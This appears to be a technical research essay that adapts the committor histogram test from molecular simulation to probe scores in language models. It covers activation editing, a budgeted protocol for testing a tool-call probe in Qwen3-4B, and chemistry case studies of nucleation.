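A few prefixes can carry nearly all the weight. If the logarithm of the weight follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, then 1,000 prefixes are only as informative as about 18 equally weighted ones. This problem tends to get worse with longer prefixes, because each token multiplies the ratio by another factor.

When a score occurs in 4% of natural prefixes, none of these methods is worth the trouble, because selecting prefixes that have it gives independent samples with little effort. Biased sampling becomes useful when the wanted score occurs perhaps once in 10,000 prefixes. It also needs text written by the model itself. For a score at the end of a prompt, another language model would have to write the user's messages, and the test result would apply to those messages.

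### Editing the activation

Editing needs no search, because it can give any prompt any score. If the raw score of a linear probe is w·h + b, the edit

h′ = h + (s − w·h − b)w/|w|²

changes it to exactly s. A raw score of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. This is the smallest change that reaches the target, and it leaves every direction at right angles to w untouched. If |w| is 0.5, moving a prompt from −4 to 0 takes a change of length 8. After the edit, the network computes the remaining layers as usual and the model writes its continuations.

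The resulting states are on the right level set but usually not in the right proportions, because an edited prompt keeps all its other properties, including those typical of its old score. In the probit model with c = 1, suppose that the missing variable averages 0 among natural prompts at q = 0 and −2 among those at q = −4, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The natural prompts at q = 0 have an average committor of 1/2. Prompts edited from q = −4 to q = 0 still have a missing variable that averages −2, so their average committor is 8%.

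Even when natural prompts with the same score all have the same committor, editing the score may have no effect, because the probe may detect only a by-product of whatever determines the outcome. Edited samples can therefore test whether the score influences the outcome, but they cannot replace natural samples.

A change along w is also only one way to reach the target. With a steering direction v,

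h″ = h + (s − w·h − b)v/(w·v)

has the same score. If the same prompts have different committors after the two edits, the score does not contain everything that matters in the edited vector.

Some edits may produce activations that no text would produce. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) argues that steering almost surely does this. The number of possible prompts is at most countable, so almost any change to an activation vector, however small, gives a vector that no prompt produces exactly. We can therefore infer little from the result alone about how much damage an edit does. That depends on how far the edited vector is from natural ones, a question the paper leaves to future work.

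A researcher can at least compare edited vectors with natural vectors at the same score, checking their lengths and the distance to the nearest neighbour. A better check would use a model of how activations are distributed. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats activation space as a probability space, though it does so to estimate the probability of rare-event regions. Repetitive or incoherent continuations are a clear sign that an edit is too large.

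### One-time and sustained edits

A chemist removes the spring before launching the runs, so the molecule moves freely from its starting state. The equivalent for a language model is to edit the activation once, at the token and layer that the probe reads, and then let the model continue normally. Editing every later token as well would be like leaving the spring attached, and would give the committor of the steered model.

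Adding a constant steering vector does not reliably hold the behaviour in place either. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked models to explain everyday and academic subjects while adding a vector for an unrelated topic to their activations at every generated token. They set the vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 for relevance. In one example, an explanation of probability turned into a discussion of standing, sitting and lying down. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake, and went back to explaining probability.

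Llama-3.3-70B restarted its answer in this way in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Four smaller models managed this in fewer than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart. With vectors made from Wikipedia articles, the last attempt was better than the first at almost the same rate, 3.6%, so the effect does not depend on how McKenzie and colleagues made their main set of vectors.

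Two of their control experiments show how much the model's output depends on text it has already written. When they gave the off-topic beginnings to an unsteered model, it restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases and nearly always improved. In the other, they kept the steering on and scored only the continuation. Its relevance was 8.7 with no earlier text, 30.4 after an on-topic passage, and 54.5 after the model's own correction. Words written during an edit remain in the prefix, where they can prolong its effect or help to undo it.

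McKenzie and colleagues did not track a probe score, so these returns are not direct evidence that the model left a level set. They also added a fixed vector at each token, which shifts the score without holding it at one value. Their judge counted only explicit restarts, so less explicit returns may be more common. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a state keeps the value an edit gives it.

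A one-time edit, by contrast, leaves the cached vectors at earlier positions unchanged, so the original information in them can still affect later tokens. If the edit has no effect, the score may not influence the outcome, or the rest of the prompt may have counteracted the edit.

Steering an average smoothly does not solve the problem. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* reports that the rate of tool calls rises steadily with steering strength, but the rate would rise the same way if prompts switched one by one from never calling a tool to always calling one.

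### A protocol for the tool-call probe

For the tool-call example, the main test should use naturally occurring states that share a coordinate value, and a secondary test should use edited states. The design below uses Qwen3-4B and the When2Call test prompts, which Esakkiraja and colleagues used to train their probe at layer 20. The probe's input vector comes from the end of the prompt, so each prompt provides one prefix.

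1. Before generating anything, fix the sampling settings, the rule for scoring outcomes and the reference distribution. Here the reference distribution is the When2Call test set without prompts that offer no tools, and with only one prompt from each group of near-duplicates.
2. Train the probe on 1,000 prompts with one recorded action each, and keep the others for the test.
3. Compute the scores of the remaining prompts. Draw 100 at random from each of three bins, 0.15 to 0.25, 0.45 to 0.55 and 0.75 to 0.85.
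4. Sample 10 continuations from each selected prompt, with a different seed each time.
5. Calculate μ and σ for each bin with Peters's noise correction, and get the intervals by a bootstrap over whole prompts.

The supply of prompts is limited. When2Call has 3,652 multiple-choice test examples, of which about 2,650 remain after training, before any exclusions. If 4% of those fall in the middle bin, it will contain a little over 100 prompts. If it contains fewer, the researcher should accept a wider interval or enlarge the collection rather than widen the bin. The researcher could add prompts from BFCL, but the reference distribution would then mix the two collections.

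The full budget, including controls, is 9,000 generations:

| Part | Prompts | Continuations per prompt | Generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Layer-20 probe, score near 0.2 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Layer-20 probe, score near 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Layer-20 probe, score near 0.8 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Random directions | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Shuffled probe, score near its median | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
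| Layer-4 probe, score near 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| One-time edit from 0.2 to 0.5 | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |
| One-time edit in a random direction | 100 | 10 | 1,000 |

The random directions show how wide the histogram is when the coordinate contains little information about tool calls. The researcher draws five random vectors, projects the activations onto each, and takes 20 prompts near the median of each projection. These prompts should resemble a random sample of the collection, so σ should be about as large as it is for the whole collection. If σ is small, the collection contains few settled prompts, and a small σ for the real probe does not show that the probe is a good coordinate.

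To make the shuffled probe, the researcher randomly reassigns the recorded actions among the training prompts and retrains the probe. Its histogram should look like the one for the random directions. A much narrower histogram suggests a fault in the procedure, such as selecting prompts by their outcomes.

A probe at a second layer provides a rival coordinate with the same reference distribution. Accuracy alone may not separate the two coordinates, because *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* found that linear probes could predict the action from most layers and token positions. The comparison is more informative if the second layer is an early one, because an early probe may detect the type of request without measuring what the model will do with it. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* found that a probe in Qwen3-8B could distinguish requests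 to act from requests to analyse as early as layer 1, with an AUC above 0.9, but that a clear preference for the token that opens a tool call appeared only at layer 27.

The two editing rows reuse the 100 prompts with scores near 0.2, whose committors the main test has already estimated. Raising their scores only to 0.5 keeps the edits small. If the score controls the outcome, the edited prompts should have roughly the same committor distribution as natural prompts at 0.5. The comparison edit has the same length but is perpendicular to w, so it leaves the score unchanged and should have little effect on the call rate.

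For a probe that takes its vector partway through the reasoning, the same budget could cover 50 prompts per level set, with two prefixes from separate responses to each prompt. The analyst can then separate variation between prompts from variation within them. Using more prefixes from fewer prompts would save little computation and make the sample less varied.

The protocol takes a modest amount of computation. In the unsteered runs of Esakkiraja and colleagues' steering experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote about 340 tokens of reasoning on average for When2Call prompts. It wrote more for the prompts that steering later flipped, so undecided prompts may need longer runs. At 700 tokens per continuation, the whole protocol takes about 6 million tokens, less than 2% of what Dorman and colleagues used for each readability estimate. Evans and colleagues launched 200 trajectories from each of 1,000 points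 to test a single level set of a cluster of seven particles, more than 20 times as many runs as this protocol needs.

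## Reading a broad or two-peaked histogram

Suppose a test at a probe score of 0.5 gives μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.24, and the interval for σ lies well above Peters's standard of 0.15. Prefixes with the same score then differ in some property that affects the outcome, but the histogram does not identify it. The probe can still be useful. If random directions give σ = 0.40 on the same collection of prompts, with the same mean, the probe accounts for more than 60% of the variance in the committors.

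This reasoning applies to true committors at exactly equal scores. Real tests use bins, outcome labels and sometimes edited activations, and each can distort a histogram even when no variable is missing.

### Checks before naming a missing variable

To check whether the bin is too wide, a researcher can halve its width. That cuts the bin's contribution to σ² to about a quarter and leaves the contribution of a missing variable almost unchanged. *Folding mechanism of a polymer chain with short-range attractions* (2015) describes a case where a narrower bin would not have helped. With potential energy as the coordinate, states within 5 units of −175.6 had committors ranging from 0 to 1. States with a committor of about 1/2 had energies anywhere from −220 to −140, a range eight times as wide as the bin.

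A mean μ away from 1/2 indicates a misplaced boundary. If μ is 0.7, even a perfect coordinate gives a peak at 0.7, which a reader expecting 1/2 could mistake for a failure of the coordinate. Collecting new prefixes at the score where μ crosses 1/2 corrects this. σ often rises as a result, because a missing variable usually has the most effect where both outcomes are equally likely.

Labelling errors that cluster in a few prompts can make a perfect coordinate fail the test. If every prompt has a committor of 1/2, but the judge labels every continuation of 10 out of 100 prompts as B, σ rises from 0 to 0.15. The researcher should read a few continuations from every prompt whose runs all got the same label, since this kind of error produces such prompts.

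Pooling edited activations with natural ones can create a second peak. The edited prompts in the earlier example had an average committor of only 8%. Mixing them with an equal number of natural prompts adds 0.044 to σ², which is enough by itself to give a σ of 0.21. A researcher can check for this effect by recalculating σ from the natural prompts alone.

### Variance between and within prompts

A histogram that pools many prompts may be broad because each prompt has its own boundary. To find out, the researcher needs at least two prefixes per prompt, all with the same score, and can then divide the variance into two parts:

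σ² = variance of the prompts' mean committors + average variance within a prompt.

Here are two invented sets of four prompts, with two prefixes from each:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Between prompts | Within prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.1, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Second set | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.06 |

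Both sets contain the same eight committors, so their histograms are identical, with σ = 0.24. In the first set, most of the variance comes from something the prompt fixes, such as its topic or the available tools. The score might still work as a coordinate within each prompt if each prompt had its own boundary. In the second set, the prompts have similar average committors, so the missing variable must arise while the model is writing.

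The variance between prompts and the variance within them are easy to estimate despite sampling noise. Two prefixes from separate responses to the same prompt have independent noise, so the covariance of their estimated committors across prompts estimates the between-prompt variance without any correction. Suppose the researcher runs 10 continuations per prefix and finds a mean committor of 0.5, a histogram variance of 0.079 and a covariance of 0.05. Peters's correction removes the sampling noise from the histogram variance, giving a total variance of σ² = (0.79 − 0.25)/9 = 0.06. Subtracting the covariance leaves a variance of 0.01 within prompts.

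For the tool-call probe, which allows only one prefix per prompt, the researcher can instead reword each request several times, keep the versions that still score about 0.5, and group them by request. Variation within a group then comes from wording, while variation between groups comes from what the user wants and which tools are available.

### Searching within the level set

The next step is to record other features of each prefix and see which of them predicts the committor among prefixes with the same score. Since the data are counts, such as 7 calls in 10 continuations, logistic regression is the natural choice. Even a feature that accounted for every difference between the true committors would explain only 76% of the variance in the estimates in the example above, because 0.019 of the histogram variance of 0.079 is sampling noise.

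A long list of features will also produce false leads. With 100 prefixes and 20 independent features that have no effect, at least one will correlate with the committor at 0.2 or more, positively or negatively, about 60% of the time. The researcher therefore has to repeat the test on fresh states.

Fresh states are necessary for another reason too. If the regression gives

log[p_B/(1 − p_B)] = a + bq + ch,

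then the improved coordinate is q + (c/b)h, and its level sets contain prefixes with many different values of q. Most of these prefixes were not in the original bin. The weight c/b is also hard to estimate from that bin alone, because q barely varies there. The three bins in the tool-call protocol, at scores near 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, would provide the variation needed.

*Non-Markovian dynamics in ice nucleation* (2025) gives a reason to run the regression only on data inside the level set. Size was by far the best predictor of an ice nucleus's committor overall, but crystallinity became essential among nuclei with a committor near 1/2. For nuclei of the same size, such as 27 molecules, crystallinity could determine whether they tended to grow or vanish.

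### Chemical order in a nickel–aluminium alloy

*Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al* describes such a search from start to finish. The researchers simulated 6,912 atoms of a molten alloy, cooled to 20% below its melting temperature. Their first proposed coordinate was the size of the largest crystalline cluster. The mean committor rose smoothly with size and crossed 1/2 at 427 atoms, but 100 configurations with clusters of that size had committors across the entire range from 0 to 1.

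Some clusters contained much of the *face-centred cubic* crystal arrangement, and others much of the *body-centred cubic* arrangement. The researchers therefore added a measure of crystallinity and tested 214 configurations with small, well-ordered clusters of about 320 atoms. The committors still ranged from 0 to 1, with slightly more values near 0 and 1 than in between.

With size and crystallinity held roughly fixed, they compared the committor with 20 further variables. Neither the proportions of the different crystal structures nor the amount of aluminium in the cluster added information about the committor. Only *chemical short-range order*, which measures how regularly nickel and aluminium atoms alternate, correlated strongly with it. Among the small, well-ordered clusters, committors were concentrated near 1 for 55 with high chemical order and near 0 for 54 with low chemical order.

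The researchers conclude that size, crystallinity and chemical order together capture the mechanism. They have strong evidence that chemical order matters, but weaker evidence that no other variable is needed. The published histograms leave out clusters with intermediate chemical order, where the mean committor is about 1/2. Those clusters would provide a stricter test, because a histogram with a mean near 0 or 1 is bound to be fairly narrow. Chemical order was also much less informative for larger, less crystalline clusters, in which several structures compete. A missing variable may therefore matter on only part of a level set.

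### A better fit with a worse level set

For the reaction of chloride with methyl chloride, Leitold and colleagues needed a variable to describe the surrounding water. The standard coordinate for this reaction is the difference between the two carbon–chlorine distances. At each value of this coordinate, they calculated the average charge on each reacting atom. Their solvent variable measures how far the charges in one configuration deviate from those averages toward the products.

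By itself, this variable predicts the outcome little better than guessing, because it averages zero at every stage of the reaction. It is useful only when combined with the standard coordinate. Leitold and colleagues also tried a third variable, the distance from the carbon atom to the plane of its three hydrogen atoms, which move to the other side of the carbon during the reaction.

| Coordinate | Log-likelihood | Committor histogram | Transmission coefficient |
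|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in distances | −1257.5 | rather flat | 0.39 ± 0.07 |
| With the solvent variable | −1178.2 | clearly better | 0.32 ± 0.07 |
| With the solvent variable and the carbon's position | −1159.5 | no improvement | not reported |

Each added variable had to raise the log-likelihood by about 4.2 to justify its inclusion, and both easily did. Yet the coordinate with the best fit did poorly in the committor test. The fit used data from launch points close to the barrier, where the carbon's position is informative. Far from the barrier, thermal motion can bring the carbon into the plane of the hydrogens even when the committor is close to 0 or 1. Leitold and colleagues think the new level set included many of these states. A retest confined to the original launch points would have missed them.

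The solvent variable did not increase the transmission coefficient, so it did not make the rate calculation more accurate. Leitold and colleagues suspect that committor tests are more sensitive to errors in a coordinate than rate calculations are, though they say this needs further work. *Learned Committors as Reaction Coordinates for Nucleation Rates* (2026) raises the similar question of whether a coordinate more faithful than cluster size would improve rate estimates for crystallisation-like transitions.

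### When two coordinates both pass

A coordinate can pass the test even if a better one exists. Minh, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Crystal Nucleation Kinetics and Mechanism*, compared crystallisation in two simple model liquids. One used the standard *Lennard-Jones* force between particles, which is strongly repulsive at short range and attractive further out, and the other used a softer version. Their first coordinate for both liquids was the size of the crystalline cluster multiplied by its crystallinity. They launched 20 runs from each of 100 configurations with predicted committors between 0.45 and 0.55. Both histograms peaked near 1/2, so the coordinate passed by their criterion.

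In the standard liquid, clusters of about 300 particles could have a committor near 1/2 with a crystallinity of either 0.20 or 0.30. Minh and colleagues traced this difference to "cloud" particles on the cluster's surface, whose arrangement is intermediate between liquid and crystal. They added the proportion of cloud particles to their list of variables and refitted. The product of this proportion and the size of the cluster's solid core now gave the best fit of any two-variable product for the standard liquid, and it also passed the histogram test.

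The first pass is weaker evidence for the product of size and crystallinity than it may seem. Minh and colleagues chose the test configurations from a two-dimensional map of size against crystallinity, so they tested the two variables as a pair. The two kinds of 300-particle cluster have about the same committor, but their products are 60 and 90, which puts them on different level sets of the product. The criterion for passing was also the location of the histogram's peak, which cannot rank two coordinates that both peak near 1/2. Comparing their values of σ after the noise correction could rank them.

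### Candidates in a language model

For a probe that takes its vector at the end of a prompt, the obvious candidates for the missing variable are properties of the request. The kind of tool offered is a strong candidate, given how much it changed Qwen3-8B's response to review requests. Prompt topic is easy to record but also easy to overfit, since sorting 100 prompts into 20 topics would explain about 19% of the variance in their estimated committors even if topic had no effect.

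Position in the text matters only for prefixes taken partway through a response. A model that has nearly finished reasoning has less opportunity to switch behaviour, as in the grid world, where changes of preferred move became rarer towards the end. Position may therefore affect the spread of the committors without affecting their mean. Suppose prefixes with a score of 0.5 have a mean committor of 1/2 both early and late in the reasoning, but σ rises from 0.1 to 0.3. A regression of the committor on position would show no effect, but calculating σ separately for early and late prefixes would show the difference. Some other variable must still determine which late prefixes lead to A and which to B.

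Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, describe another candidate that changes during the reasoning. They recorded one activation vector at the end of each sentence, compressed these vectors, and fitted a statistical model that switches among a few discrete states, each with its own rule for predicting the next vector. In four models trained to reason, the average chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next was 77 to 82%, which implies visits of about four to six sentences. The chance was 70 to 78% in the corresponding base models, so persistence alone does not distinguish the two groups. The more consistent difference was that the reasoning models switched between states less randomly.

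Harrasse and colleagues found that the states correspond to different stages of reasoning, so two prefixes with the same probe score might have different committors because they are in different states. There is some evidence that the states carry information about the final outcome. Harrasse and colleagues used them to discard partial responses that seemed likely to fail, and this method beat *self-consistency*, which samples several responses and takes the most common answer, in 11 of 12 combinations of model and data set, by up to 12.5 percentage points. But a good probe might already capture the same information, and only a comparison at equal probe scores would show whether it does.

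They also shuffled the state labels, and the statistical model then predicted the next activation vector less well. They count this as a causal intervention, but it changes only the labels in the statistical model and leaves the network's activations unchanged. The result supports the claim that the states differ from one another, but it doesn't show that they control what the network does.

Using these labels in a committor regression can introduce a subtler error, because the fitting procedure assigns a state to each sentence using the whole response, including later sentences. The later text gives information about the outcome, and so about the committor. In the example with μ = 0.5 and σ² = 0.06, prefixes whose original response ended in B have an average committor of 0.62, and the others average 0.38. A label that contained only the original ending would therefore look like a missing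 variable. The researcher should recompute the state using only the text up to the cut.

### Two peaks

Ten continuations per prefix are enough to tell two strong peaks from a flat distribution. If the committors are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the number of continuations that end in a given behaviour is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, so all ten will end the same way for about 18 of 100 prefixes. If this happens for 60 of the 100, the distribution has peaks near 0 and 1.

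For molecules, *Pathways to self-organization* associates two peaks with a barrier in a direction that the coordinate ignores. A flat histogram arises if the system diffuses freely in that direction. In the probit model, a missing variable with a bell-shaped distribution produces two peaks when its effect is strong enough, so two peaks in a language model need not mean that some hidden property has two distinct values.

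One explanation for two peaks is that the prompt has already settled the choice, and the deciding information is somewhere the probe does not read, such as another layer or the cached vectors for the tool description. For a prefix taken partway through the reasoning, the researcher can check this by cutting the same response at earlier points and estimating the committor there. If it was already close to 0 or 1 several sentences earlier, the model had settled on a choice before the probe gave its score of 0.5.

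Another explanation is that two routes lead to the same behaviour. Suppose a model calls a search tool when a question needs recent information or when the user asks for a search. Let x₁ and x₂ measure these two properties on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the model calls the tool if and only if at least one of them exceeds 0.7. Prompts with (x₁, x₂) equal to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all have the same sum, but only the first two lead to a call.

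No choice of weights can fix this, because any linear score puts the third prompt exactly midway between the other two, while a score that rises with the committor would have to put it below both. The larger of x₁ and x₂ would work as a coordinate, but it is not a linear function of the activations. A separate probe for each kind of request might also work.

To distinguish these explanations, a researcher can train further probes on the resampled frequencies of prefixes in the level set and check them on new prompts:

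| What separates the two peaks | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Another linear probe on the same vector | the original probe leaves out a direction that matters |
| A non-linear probe on the same vector, but no linear one | two routes, or some other curved boundary |
| Only probes on other layers or positions | the deciding information is outside the vector |
| None of these | the probes are too weak or have too little data, or labelling errors created a peak |

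The third row requires some caution, because a failed probe does not prove that a vector lacks the information. A probe with more training data might find it.

### What a narrow peak does not prove

A histogram can have a single narrow peak even when trajectories follow more than one route. In *The Role of Concentration in Determining NaCl Nucleation Mechanism*, the coordinate was the size of the crystalline nucleus multiplied by its degree of order. It gave a strong peak near 1/2 at all three concentrations of dissolved salt. But in some of the 3,992 successful trajectories, the crystal and the dense cluster of ions around it grew together, while in others a large disordered cluster formed first and crystallised more gradually.

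Both patterns occurred at every concentration, with no barrier between them, and the second became more common as the concentration rose. At the higher concentrations, the transition states had larger disordered clusters around crystalline nuclei of similar size and order. The narrow peak is evidence that, once the coordinate is known, the size of the disordered cluster has little effect on the committor, although it still affects how the crystal forms. Similarly, the coordinate for the softer liquid studied by Minh and colleagues passed the test even though some crystals grew through a body-centred cubic structure and others through a face-centred one.

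Ma and Li call passing the committor test the necessary and sufficient condition for validating a reaction coordinate. This follows from their definition of the true coordinates as the few essential ones that fully determine the committor. The restriction to a few coordinates matters because any accurate predictor of the committor passes the test by construction, however many inputs it has. For example, a researcher could define q as the share of 1,000 continuations that call a tool. Prefixes with q = 0.5 would then have true committors within a few percentage points of 1/2, so the histogram would be very narrow. But this coordinate only measures how often the model calls the tool and doesn't explain why.

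A neural network trained to predict the committor has the same limitation until someone analyses what it uses. In *Computing the Committor with the Committor*, Kang, Trizio and Parrinello (2024) first learn the committor and use it to collect many transition states. Then, as a separate step, they rank the molecule's degrees of freedom by how strongly they are involved in the transition. For a linear probe on activations, the weights show which direction it reads but not what that direction represents.

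A coordinate that passes the test may be only a by-product of whatever determines the behaviour. If a probe reads an exact copy of the deciding property, and nothing later in the network uses that copy, σ is 0 at every score, but editing the copy to raise the score from 0.2 to 0.5 would leave the call rate at 20%.
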